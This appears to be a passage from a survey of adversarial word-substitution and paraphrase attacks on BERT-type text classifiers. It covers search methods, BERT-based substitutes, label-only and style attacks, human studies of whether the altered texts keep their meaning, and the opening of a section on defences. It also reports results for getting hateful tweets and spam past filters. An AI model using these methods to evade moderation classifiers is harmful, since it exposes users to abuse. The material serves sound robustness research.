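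One film review in the paper reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." When TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", WordLSTM's classification switched from negative to positive, though few readers would consider the altered review positive.

Other edits did change the right answer. A sentence saying that a kid in a red hat is running implies that "a kid is running", but not that "a girl is running", so a model that changes its answer when "girl" replaces "kid" has made no mistake. Jin and colleagues list this kind of error themselves, along with wrong word senses, as when "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

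The human evaluation supports a narrower claim than the attack results might suggest. It left out news items, where TextFooler changed the most words, and film reviews altered to fool BERT, which needed more changes than those altered to fool WordLSTM. The similarity question was also easy to pass. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) object that people may call two sentences similar just because few words differ. Participants in later studies rated TextFooler's texts lower.

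### What greedy search gives up

TextFooler chooses substitutions for one position at a time, so it can miss combinations that would work. In the invented review, if "grabbing" were not available, TextFooler would replace "gripping" with "exciting" (0.61), then "fine" with "decent" (0.55), and fail. "A riveting story with decent acting" might score 0.47, but TextFooler would never try it because it had already rejected "riveting" when replacing the first word.

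Other methods search more widely. Greedy search without a ranking tries every substitute at every position before each swap, so it can choose the best position as well as the best word. Beam search does the same but keeps several versions of the text at each step. Particle swarm search, which Zang and colleagues adapted to text, maintains a population of versions. In each round, every version may copy words from the best text in its own history and from the best text found so far across all versions.

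The extra freedom requires more queries. For a text of W words with up to T substitutes each, ranked search needs on the order of W × T queries. Plain greedy search needs on the order of W² × T, because it goes through the whole text again after every swap. Keeping a beam of b versions multiplies that number by b.

Yoo and colleagues measured what attacks gain from these queries by comparing search methods with the same substitutes and constraints. They attacked BERT classifiers, and the query counts are averages over successful attacks. The last column uses substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning and offers more substitutes than WordNet.

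| Search method | Yelp reviews, WordNet | Short film reviews, HowNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 54.3% (238 queries) | 53.6% (59) |
| Ranked by PWWS | 58.2% (395) | 73.6% (205) |
| Plain greedy | 63.2% (1,480) | 78.6% (214) |
| Beam search, eight versions | 67.3% (9,674) | 81.2% (632) |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% (8,257) | 80.0% (1,670) |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% (28,971) | 82.4% (2,039) |

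On the short reviews, plain greedy search succeeded 25 percentage points more often than ranking by deletion but used about 155 more queries. On the longer Yelp reviews, it succeeded 9 points more often but used over 1,200 more queries. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked search for anything longer than a few sentences. They doubt that PWWS is worth using, because it needed more queries than plain greedy search in 8 of their 15 experiments, and plain greedy search was 2.5% more successful on average.

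Ranked search also changes more words than necessary. In a comparison on Yelp reviews whose predicted label every method flipped, using substitutes from a counter-fitted embedding, search that ranked words by the effect of deleting them changed 6.9% of the words, while plain greedy search changed 3.4%.

Zang and colleagues found a larger gap when attacking BERT on IMDB reviews of up to 100 words. All three search methods they compared used WordNet synonyms. The greedy search from PWWS succeeded on 73.0% of reviews, a genetic algorithm on 92.9% and particle swarm search on 96.2%. They counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than a quarter of the words.

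Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler flipped the classification of 99.7% of IMDB reviews, against 97.0% for the genetic attack, but this advantage came from TextFooler's looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's constraints and ran them against BERT on short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% and TextFooler's on 91.1%. TextFooler's search still used far fewer queries, at 77 per review instead of 3,226.

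Wider search helps less when the constraints leave few substitutes to combine. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found that the average word had 0.72 neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding under a strict cosine threshold of 0.9. Under constraints that included this threshold, they attacked BERT on short film reviews by going through the text repeatedly, picking permitted substitutes at random and keeping those that lowered the score. This succeeded 17.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for ranking by deletion and 22.0% for particle swarm search, and took half as many queries as ranking by deletion. Without the constraints, random picking flipped 98.7% of the reviews but changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 16.4% for ranking by deletion and 9.2% for plain greedy search.

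## 2020–2021: BERT-generated substitutes, label-only attacks and sentence rewriting

TextFooler and PWWS take substitutes from fixed lists that don't depend on the surrounding text. In 2020, three teams used a masked language model instead. Roth and colleagues find that its suggestions fit the sentence better and include fewer rare words, which tend to make readers suspicious. But the model uses a lot of memory and time, and the attacker has to generate new candidates for every text.

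### BERT-Attack

In BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues use one copy of BERT to fool another. The target copy has usually been fine-tuned to classify texts, while the attacker's copy has not and still predicts words.

The attacker first finds the words that matter most to the target:

I(w) = o_Y(S) − o_Y(S∖w)

Here o_Y is the target's raw score for the correct label Y, S is the text, and S∖w is the text with the word w replaced by a mask symbol. TextFooler deletes the word instead. The attacker changes words in order of importance, starting with the most important, up to a fixed percentage of the words. In a test on sentence pairs, this order lowered the target's accuracy to 7.9%, compared with 20.2% for a random order and 27.2% when starting with the least important words.

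To find substitutes, the attacker runs BERT once over the original text and takes its K most probable words at every position. A masked language model normally predicts hidden words, but BERT-Attack leaves every word visible. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could rank "dog" just as high, because both make a fluent sentence. With "cat" visible, the predictions stay closer to its meaning. Leaving the words visible also saves time, because hiding them would require a separate run for each one. But because BERT runs only once, the candidates for later words don't reflect the swaps already made.

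BERT splits rare words that aren't in its vocabulary into pieces called sub-words and makes K predictions for each piece, so a word with t pieces has K^t possible substitutes. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives K as 48, which makes 110,592 combinations for a word with three pieces. BERT-Attack ranks the combinations by how probable BERT finds them and keeps the top K. When Li and colleagues skipped split words instead, accuracy after attack on Yelp reviews was 7.1% rather than 5.1%.

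The attack then removes stop words from the candidates and, for sentiment tasks, uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. It does not check parts of speech. The rest of the search works like TextFooler's, except that BERT-Attack accepts the first candidate that flips the label instead of looking for the most similar one.

Li and colleagues compared the two attacks on BERT classifiers. Each cell gives TextFooler's result first and BERT-Attack's second.

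| Dataset | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB film reviews | 13.6% / 11.4% | 6.1% / 4.4% | 1,134 / 454 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Yelp reviews | 6.6% / 5.1% | 12.8% / 4.1% | 743 / 273 | 0.74 / 0.77 |
| AG's News | 12.5% / 10.6% | 22.0% / 15.4% | 357 / 213 | 0.57 / 0.63 |
| Fake news | 19.3% / 15.5% | 11.7% / 1.1% | 4,403 / 1,558 | 0.76 / 0.81 |

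BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only slightly further than TextFooler, but it changed fewer words and used far fewer queries. The difference was largest on fake news, where it changed about 10 words in an average article of 885, compared with about 104 for TextFooler. It was also faster, taking 16 seconds per IMDB review instead of 42, because it did not run a sentence encoder on every candidate.

BERT-Attack had looser constraints, however. According to Hauser and colleagues, it requires a sentence similarity of only 0.2, while TextFooler's threshold is equivalent to 0.878. BERT-Attack was also weaker in some settings. When editing the short second sentences in SNLI, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 7.4%, while TextFooler reduced it to 4.0%. Li and colleagues think these short sentences give BERT too little context, and suggest adding synonym lists. On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced WordLSTM's accuracy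 from 89.8% to 10.2%, whereas TextFooler had reduced it to 0.3%.

Three people judged 100 original and 100 altered IMDB reviews. Their majority label was correct for 91% of the originals and 85% of the altered reviews. On sentence pairs, the judges' accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. In one altered IMDB review, "i highly recommend it" became "i inordinately recommend it", and the classifier labelled the review negative. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT sometimes supplies antonyms or unrelated words.

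### Inserting and merging words

Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, developed a similar attack that does hide the word before BERT makes its predictions, so it depends more on its filters. It takes the top 50 predictions and keeps those that give a sentence with a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. A replacement must also be the same part of speech as the original word.

BAE can insert words as well as replace them. It goes through the words in order of importance and, depending on the mode, does one of the following:

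- BAE-R replaces the word.
- BAE-I inserts a new word to its left or right.
- BAE-R/I does either one.
- BAE-R+I replaces the word and then inserts another beside it.

The results below are for a BERT classifier of short film reviews that was 85.3% accurate without an attack.

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Average similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 30.7% | 0.90 |
| BAE-R | 44.1% | 0.87 |
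| BAE-I | 32.1% | 0.96 |
| BAE-R/I | 20.3% | 0.94 |
| BAE-R+I | 19.2% | 0.92 |

TextFooler lowered accuracy less here than in its original test, where accuracy fell to 11.5%. Its altered reviews were also closer to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.90 instead of 0.65, so the constraints were probably stricter.

Garg and Ramakrishnan found that replacement alone was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven datasets, but stronger in 13 of 14 tests against two older networks. They suspect that words predicted by BERT have less effect on a classifier built from the same BERT model.

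Most of BAE's advantage came from insertion. BAE-I turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and BERT labelled the result negative. Insertion keeps every original word, which helps explain the high similarity scores. BAE-R+I scored higher on similarity than BAE-R, but people found its texts less natural and were less likely to label their sentiment correctly. On one dataset, average naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 4.26 for the originals, 3.91 for BAE-R, 3.71 for BAE-R+I and 3.17 for TextFooler.

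BAE's success also depends heavily on its similarity threshold. When Hauser and colleagues ran it with a threshold of 0.936, it fooled BERT on 14.3% of AG's News items. BERT-Attack, with a threshold of 0.2, succeeded on 79.4%.

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack called CLARE. It can replace or insert a word, and it added a third kind of edit, merging two neighbouring words into one. It might change "cybersecurity chief" in a news item to "security chief", "cybersecurity program chief" or "chief". TextFooler can't change "cybersecurity" because the word is not in its vocabulary.

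For each possible edit, CLARE puts a mask in the text and asks RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, to fill it. A word z is a candidate if it passes two tests:

p(z | masked text) > k and Sim(x, x_z) > ℓ

Here x is the original text, x_z is the text with z in place of the mask, and k and ℓ are thresholds that the attacker sets. CLARE queries the target with each candidate and chooses the one that most lowers the correct label's probability. It keeps the best of the three edits at each position, then applies the kept edits to the text, most damaging first, until the target's prediction changes.

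CLARE orders its edits by the damage each one does, whereas BERT-Attack and BAE rank words before generating substitutes. But CLARE has to test every candidate at every position before making its first edit, which takes many queries.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 AG's News items of up to 100 words, with BERT as the target. The original items had an average perplexity of 62.8. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

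| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 |
| CLARE, replacing only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 85.6 |
| CLARE, inserting only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 93.1 |
| CLARE, merging only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 95.3 |
| CLARE, all three | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 |
| CLARE without the threshold k | 95.7% | 6.8% | 162.8 |

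Even when limited to replacement, CLARE slightly outperformed BERT-Attack, which Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute to the better order in which it replaces words. Combining the three types of edit helped more. Removing the language model's threshold made the attack much more successful but the texts much less fluent.

Insertions and merges make the perturbation rate harder to measure. A position-by-position comparison would count nearly every word after an insertion as changed. CLARE therefore counts an insertion as one change, and a merge as one change if either original word survives or two if neither does.

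Crowdworkers compared CLARE's and TextFooler's versions of 300 news items that both had altered successfully. They judged CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original in 56% of their answers, and TextFooler's in 16%. They identified the correct topic 68% of the time for CLARE's texts and 71% of the time for the unaltered items.

Some of CLARE's edits still changed the meaning of the text. In a story about Sprint's plans for mobile phones, "live television" became "cable television". In another text, where a character tries out a spell, "nothing happened" became "nothing unexpected happened". Both sentences are fluent, but Hauser and colleagues point out that a word can fit its context without preserving the meaning.

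### Attacks that see only the label

BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE use the target model's scores to choose their edits, which a label-only attacker cannot do. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) instead start with a text that already fools the model and work back towards the original. *HQA-Attack* (2024) calls this the first label-only attack on text, although *TextDecepter* (2020) had proposed one about four months earlier.

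The attack has three stages:

1. Replace words at random positions with random synonyms until the label flips, changing at most 30% of the words. The synonyms come from the 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding and must be the same part of speech.
2. Put each original word back on its own and note which restorations leave the label wrong. Make these restorations one after another, starting with the one that gives the highest sentence similarity, and stop before the label becomes correct again.
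3. Use a genetic algorithm to find better synonyms for the words that are still changed.

Suppose the random replacements turn the invented review "A gripping story with fine acting" into "A grabbing tale with decent acting", which the classifier labels negative. The attacker can restore "story" and "fine" without changing the label. Restoring "gripping" would make the label positive, so the attacker keeps "grabbing" for now. In the third stage, the attacker looks for a word closer in meaning to "gripping" that keeps the label negative.

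The genetic algorithm resembles the one from 2018, but the earlier attack selected texts with a higher probability of the wrong label. Here every text in the population already has the wrong label, and the attack selects those most similar to the original. A mutation picks one changed word and first tries restoring the original word. If that makes the label correct, it tries each synonym and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong. Crossover works as before, except that the attack discards any result that the target labels correctly. The algorithm runs for up to 100 generations with a population of about 30.

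On IMDB reviews, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 1.1% while changing 3.1% of the words. On AG's News, it lowered accuracy to 5.8% while changing 12.2% of the words. Both results were better than TextFooler's, even though TextFooler uses the model's probabilities. But the label-only attack had the advantage of setting no minimum sentence similarity and being able to return to the same word up to 25 times, whereas TextFooler never undoes a swap. Maheshwary and colleagues did not compare the number of queries.

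They also measured what each stage contributed on IMDB:

| Stages used | Words changed | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random replacement only | 20.1% | 0.60 |
| Random replacement and restoring words | 6.0% | 0.80 |
| Random replacement and genetic search | 4.2% | 0.81 |
| All three | 3.1% | 0.89 |

Restoring words did most of the work, and it made the genetic search at least five times faster by leaving fewer positions to improve.

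Human judges gave 96% of the altered IMDB reviews and 92% of the altered SNLI sentences their original label, but some of the published examples are questionable. In one, the first sentence says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the second, which follows from it, says that someone could reach them in that time. After the attack changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the second sentence, BERT no longer labeled it as following from the first, which is arguably correct.

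Later attacks tried to use fewer queries. Guo and colleagues argue that the genetic algorithm needs many queries to maintain its population and easily gets stuck on a solution that small changes can't improve. Their attack, LBA, still begins with random replacements, then changes one altered word at a time. It records which positions have been involved in label flips and uses this record, along with similarity and fluency, to decide whether to query the model with a new version.

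Liang and colleagues criticise starting from a heavily altered text, because it is far from the original and takes many queries to repair. Their PivotAttack starts from the original and looks for a small set of words that keeps the label stable. To test a set, it leaves those words in place, masks others at random and counts how often the label stays the same. For "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping only "great" did not preserve the label often enough, but keeping both "great" and "character" did. PivotAttack then replaces the words in this set with synonyms. A statistical procedure directs most of the queries to the sets that are hardest to tell apart, which lets the attack work within a limit of 100 queries.

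*Q-FAKER* (2025) goes further and sends no queries to the target while preparing the attack. It builds the altered text using a substitute model, trained on different data from the target's, and gets one attempt against the target.

### Rewriting whole sentences

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, introduced StyleAdv, an attack that changes the style of a whole sentence instead of replacing individual words. A positive film review can still be positive when rewritten like a Bible verse, and the attack tests whether a sentiment classifier still labels it that way.

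StyleAdv relies on STRAP, an existing system for changing the style of a text. STRAP has one model that paraphrases sentences into plain wording and a separate model for each style, trained to turn plain versions of sentences in that style back into the originals. To rewrite a new sentence, STRAP paraphrases it into plain wording and passes the result to the model for the desired style.

Qi and colleagues used five styles: Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets. The attacker generates paraphrases in all five and submits them to the target. If several change the label, the attacker keeps the one most similar to the original. If none does, STRAP can produce new paraphrases from a different random seed, within a limit of 50 queries. The attacker only needs to see the label the target predicts.

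StyleAdv uses similarity only to choose between paraphrases that have already succeeded, and it sets no minimum score. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) rebuilt StyleAdv, and when Qi and colleagues were asked which similarity model to use for the rebuild, they replied that any would do.

The table gives StyleAdv's success rates against BERT and two smaller models derived from it. The last column is for SCPN, an earlier attack that paraphrases sentences by changing their syntax.

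| Dataset | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT | SCPN against BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate speech | 51.3% | 59.0% | 31.0% | 6.6% |
| AG's News | 58.4% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 33.0% |

Hate speech was the hardest to disguise. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifiers rely on particular abusive words, which are difficult to replace by paraphrasing. In 2025, researchers tried attacks from this period on AI reviewers.

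The human evaluation makes the success rates much less impressive. Three people voted on whether each of 200 successful paraphrases of film reviews had the same sentiment as the original. Only 49.5% did, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer in about half of the cases. SCPN did slightly worse, at 43%.

STRAP was probably part of the problem, because it was far from reliable, though much better than earlier systems. In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020), its Shakespeare rewrites scored 47.3 on a combined measure of style, similarity and fluency that used human ratings, compared with 9.3 for the previous best system.

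Even a paraphrase that keeps the sentiment can lose information. One film review called a documentary "an eye-opener" for people unfamiliar with Pentecostal practices and "hell houses", staged religious shows about damnation. The version rewritten as a tweet began "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea", and the classifier changed its label from positive to negative. The tweet also replaced "hell houses" with "hell", though Qi and colleagues say it keeps the meaning.

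## 2020–2022: whether the altered texts keep their meaning

From 2020, several teams asked people whether texts altered by word substitution still meant the same as the originals, and the answers were mostly negative. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most of the attacks it tested fooled the target models, but often produced unnatural language and failed to properly preserve the correct label.

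### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues list four requirements that an attacker might set: the altered text keeps its meaning, gains no grammatical errors, stays close to the original in spelling, and doesn't look altered. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" fails the first, and "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" fails the second. Some attackers don't need all four. People who download an illegally copied document, for example, don't mind if it looks altered, as long as they can read it.

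Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler on BERT and the genetic attack on a recurrent network. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten crowdworkers rated each of 100 successful examples. The workers saw both versions with the differences highlighted and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4, or "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

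In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, which seems reasonable given the new wording.

LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". When workers judged whether short film reviews were real or computer-altered, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

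Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set new thresholds. They first asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two words. TextFooler accepts 0.5. With the word threshold fixed, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 from each. They chose 0.98, where the judges agreed on average that the meaning was the same. (These sentence scores come from a version of BERT, not from the Universal Sentence Encoder.)

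They added these thresholds and LanguageTool to TextFooler and called the result TFAdjusted. The table compares the two attacks on BERT. MNLI, like SNLI, is a dataset of sentence pairs.

| Dataset | TextFooler's success rate | TFAdjusted's success rate | Meaning rating, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 |
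| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated |

The word threshold reduced the attack's success rate the most. Without it, TFAdjusted succeeded on 52.9% of the short film reviews, compared with 28.7% without the sentence threshold and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

The new success rates could understate or overstate BERT's weakness. Hauser and colleagues point out that the thresholds also exclude many substitutions that people consider valid. But Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, noticed that many of TFAdjusted's edits just put a verb in the wrong form. A high word threshold favours such edits because different forms of a word tend to be closer in the embedding than true synonyms. LanguageTool often misses these errors, finding only 0.97 per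 text when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs in the wrong form.

### Judging one substitution at a time

Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT classifiers of AG's News items and short Yelp reviews, and took 100 substitutions from each attack. Crowdworkers saw the original and altered fragments with the changed word highlighted. For each substitution, five workers rated their agreement that it preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In a separate test, ten workers rated pairs of words without context.

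| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5 in context | Above 6 in context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | 2% |

A score of 4 is neutral and 5 means "somewhat agree", so on average people thought all four attacks changed the meaning. PWWS did much worse once people saw the context, which suggests that its synonyms often match the wrong sense of the word. BAE did worst even though it had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four.

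In a trial run, many of the workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added an explanation that a word can fit the same context without preserving the meaning, and included test pairs to catch careless answers.

Chiang and Lee reached a similar conclusion about PWWS without human judges. They examined 26,600 of its substitutions in AG's News items and found that only 20.2% were WordNet synonyms for the original word's sense in the text. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense, like "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". These figures are approximate because a program predicted the sense of each word.

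They also tested whether the Universal Sentence Encoder could catch bad substitutions. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even after they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the average score stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher.

### From single words to whole texts

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how many texts keep their meaning. They count a substitution as valid if its average rating is at least 5, and a text as valid only if all its substitutions are valid. If a share p of substitutions is valid, and each is valid independently of the others, a text with i substitutions is valid with probability pⁱ.

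For TextFooler, p is 0.24. A text with one change has a 24% chance of being valid. With two changes the chance is 0.24² ≈ 5.8%, and with three it is 0.24³ ≈ 1.4%. The overall estimate averages over the number of changes:

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ P(i) · pⁱ

Here P(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. By this calculation, the share of successful attacks that preserve meaning is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

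They acknowledge that the substitutions in a text aren't independent, since each one affects the choice of the next. They think this makes their estimates too generous, partly because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes, even if each change is acceptable on its own.

But the estimates could also be too low, because valid substitutions may cluster in certain texts, such as those whose important words have close synonyms. If every text had the same number of changes and all the valid substitutions fell in the same texts, 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid, six times the estimate, but only 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. The conclusion is therefore much safer for the two BERT-based attacks than for TextFooler. All these percentages are rough because they are based on only 100 substitutions per attack.

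### What a modest similarity rule does

Hauser and colleagues also measured how much the attacks depend on poor substitutes. They required each new word to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original in the counter-fitted embedding. TextFooler already applies this threshold, which still lets many bad substitutes through.

| Attack | AG's News, before → after | Yelp, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
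| BERT-Attack | 79.4% → 20.7% | 93.5% → 49.5% |
| PWWS | 65.0% → 16.4% | 92.2% → 33.3% |
| BAE | 14.3% → 0.3% | 31.5% → 0.4% |

The BERT-based attacks lost most of their substitutes because few of the words BERT predicts are also close neighbours in the embedding. BAE had almost none left because it also requires high sentence similarity.

TextFooler's sentence-similarity check is weak because it compares each new version of a text with the previous one, so the text can drift from the original in small steps. When Hauser and colleagues compared each version with the original at the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the similarity thresholds to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences lowered the rate further, to 7.5% on AG's News and 11.1% on Yelp.

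### Why the original studies looked better

The papers that introduced these attacks had reported much better human ratings. In TextFooler's original evaluation, altered film reviews scored 0.91 out of 1 for similarity. Hauser and colleagues think the main difference is in how researchers presented the texts and what they asked. The original studies had people compare whole texts without highlighting the changes. Someone comparing two long reviews that differ in a few words may not notice that one of those words is wrong.

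Morris and colleagues warn that asking raters how similar two texts are, rather than whether they mean the same, favours synonym attacks. The crowdworking platform they used offers a ready-made questionnaire that asks about similarity.

Other studies ask people only to label the altered text, which is an easier test to pass and doesn't show whether the text kept its meaning. A reader might still guess that a reviewer liked the film after "Great character interaction" is changed to the odd "Gargantuan character interaction". In *SemAttack* (2022), which introduced another word-substitution attack, people labelled 93.9% of the altered Yelp reviews correctly, only about two points below their score on unaltered ones.

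Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked whether people could do better than the algorithms. Crowdworkers tried to fool RoBERTa on 170 IMDB reviews by replacing single words, and saw the model's prediction after every change. They were told to keep the text grammatical and preserve its meaning. They succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, but other people judged that only 58% of the successful texts kept their original sentiment. TextFooler succeeded on 99.4%, and 93% of those kept their sentiment. The crowdworkers needed far fewer queries, 10.9 on average, but most comparisons found no significant difference in how natural the texts were.

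### Whether attackers need to hide their edits

Researchers often say that adversarial edits should be imperceptible, which can mean two things. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes edits that are hard to see, such as small misspellings, from edits that preserve meaning, such as synonym substitutions.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that many real attackers don't need to hide their changes. Someone sending an abusive message needs it to get past the filter and readers to understand the abuse, but it doesn't matter if they notice strange spellings or extra words. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful message and using few queries above making small changes and writing fluently. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) had already called synonym and paraphrase attacks implausible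 for spam and social media posts.

This reply doesn't work for synonym attacks, though, because they often destroy the message as well. Chen and colleagues compared them with a simple attack of their own that imitates real users by misspelling words and adding irrelevant ones. Three people rated how much of its harmful content each altered text kept, from 0 (none) to 2 (all). For toxic comments, the simple attack averaged 1.98, PWWS 0.94, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. In one offensive tweet, PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer", a person who drinks toasts.

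The simple attack also got 72.4% of hateful and offensive tweets past a BERT classifier, compared with 56.8% for BERT-Attack and about 10% for TextFooler and PWWS. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks, because they were designed to use scores and Chen and colleagues gave them only the predicted label. The simple attack also altered the tweets heavily, making more than 1,000 single-character changes per tweet on average. The highest success rate of any attack on spam was 6.5%.

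*Perturbations in the Wild* also draws on human writing, with an attack that uses misspellings collected from real texts. The attack fooled BERT about 83% of the time. Human evaluators found that its altered texts preserved meaning better than TextBugger's and were harder to distinguish from human writing.

Some attackers cannot ignore style, and Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* gives the example of a scam message that begins "You have win the lottery", which might get past a filter but would make most readers suspicious.

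The largest human study of attacks for this situation, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 people about texts of up to 50 words from film and service reviews. Nine attacks had altered the texts to fool DistilBERT. Participants labelled the sentiment of each text and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. They also rated whether altered texts had the same meaning as their originals, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The table shows six of the nine attacks.

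| Text | Labelled correctly | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

People labelled BAE's and CLARE's texts barely better than chance, although they suspected them of being altered less often than TextFooler's. A masked language model can apparently write a sentence that looks normal but expresses a different opinion from the original. CLARE had scored higher than TextFooler on meaning in its original evaluation, but that study used news items and asked which of two altered texts was closer to the original.

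Dyrmishi and colleagues chose altered texts spread roughly evenly by the share of words changed, up to 40%, so their averages don't represent what each attack typically produces. They found no link between that share and whether people labelled the text correctly, but texts with more changes looked more suspicious to them.

Automatic measures remain common. *Q-FAKER* tests its attack on the security tasks that Chen and colleagues collected, but still judges the quality of its texts by sentence similarity, perplexity and grammatical errors.

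### Which claims about BERT survive

When researchers set stricter rules for word swaps, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell to between 5% and 15% in Morris and colleagues' tests and to about 10% in Hauser and colleagues' strictest test. The high success rates therefore don't show that BERT misclassifies most texts after synonym swaps that keep the meaning. BERT may still be more vulnerable than the lower rates suggest, because another search method or source of synonyms might find valid edits that TextFooler missed.

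At least for TextFooler and sentiment, the evidence better supports the weaker claim that BERT-type classifiers mislabel many altered reviews that people can still label correctly. This is compatible with Hauser and colleagues' 4% estimate, because a review can lose details or become awkward to read and still be clearly positive. BAE and CLARE can't be defended this way, because their altered reviews often left people unsure of the sentiment.

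Many of these errors probably come from unfamiliar words. Hauser and colleagues found that the typical word TextFooler removed from AG's News items appeared 736 times in the classifier's training data, while the typical replacement appeared only 18 times. The replacements were also often more common in news about a different topic, so the change in the classifier's answer was partly justified.

Models also misclassify some altered texts that keep their meaning. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive after Morris and colleagues' stricter attack changed "film" to "films".

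## 2018–2026: defences against word substitution

If a classifier fails mainly on words it has rarely seen, its developers can add such words to the training data. They can also clean each text before classifying it, average the classifier's answers over several altered copies of the text, or prove that no swap from a fixed list of synonyms will change the answer.

### Training on altered text

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that keep the average loss L on the training texts low. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst altered version of each text instead:

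min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(x′, y, θ) ]

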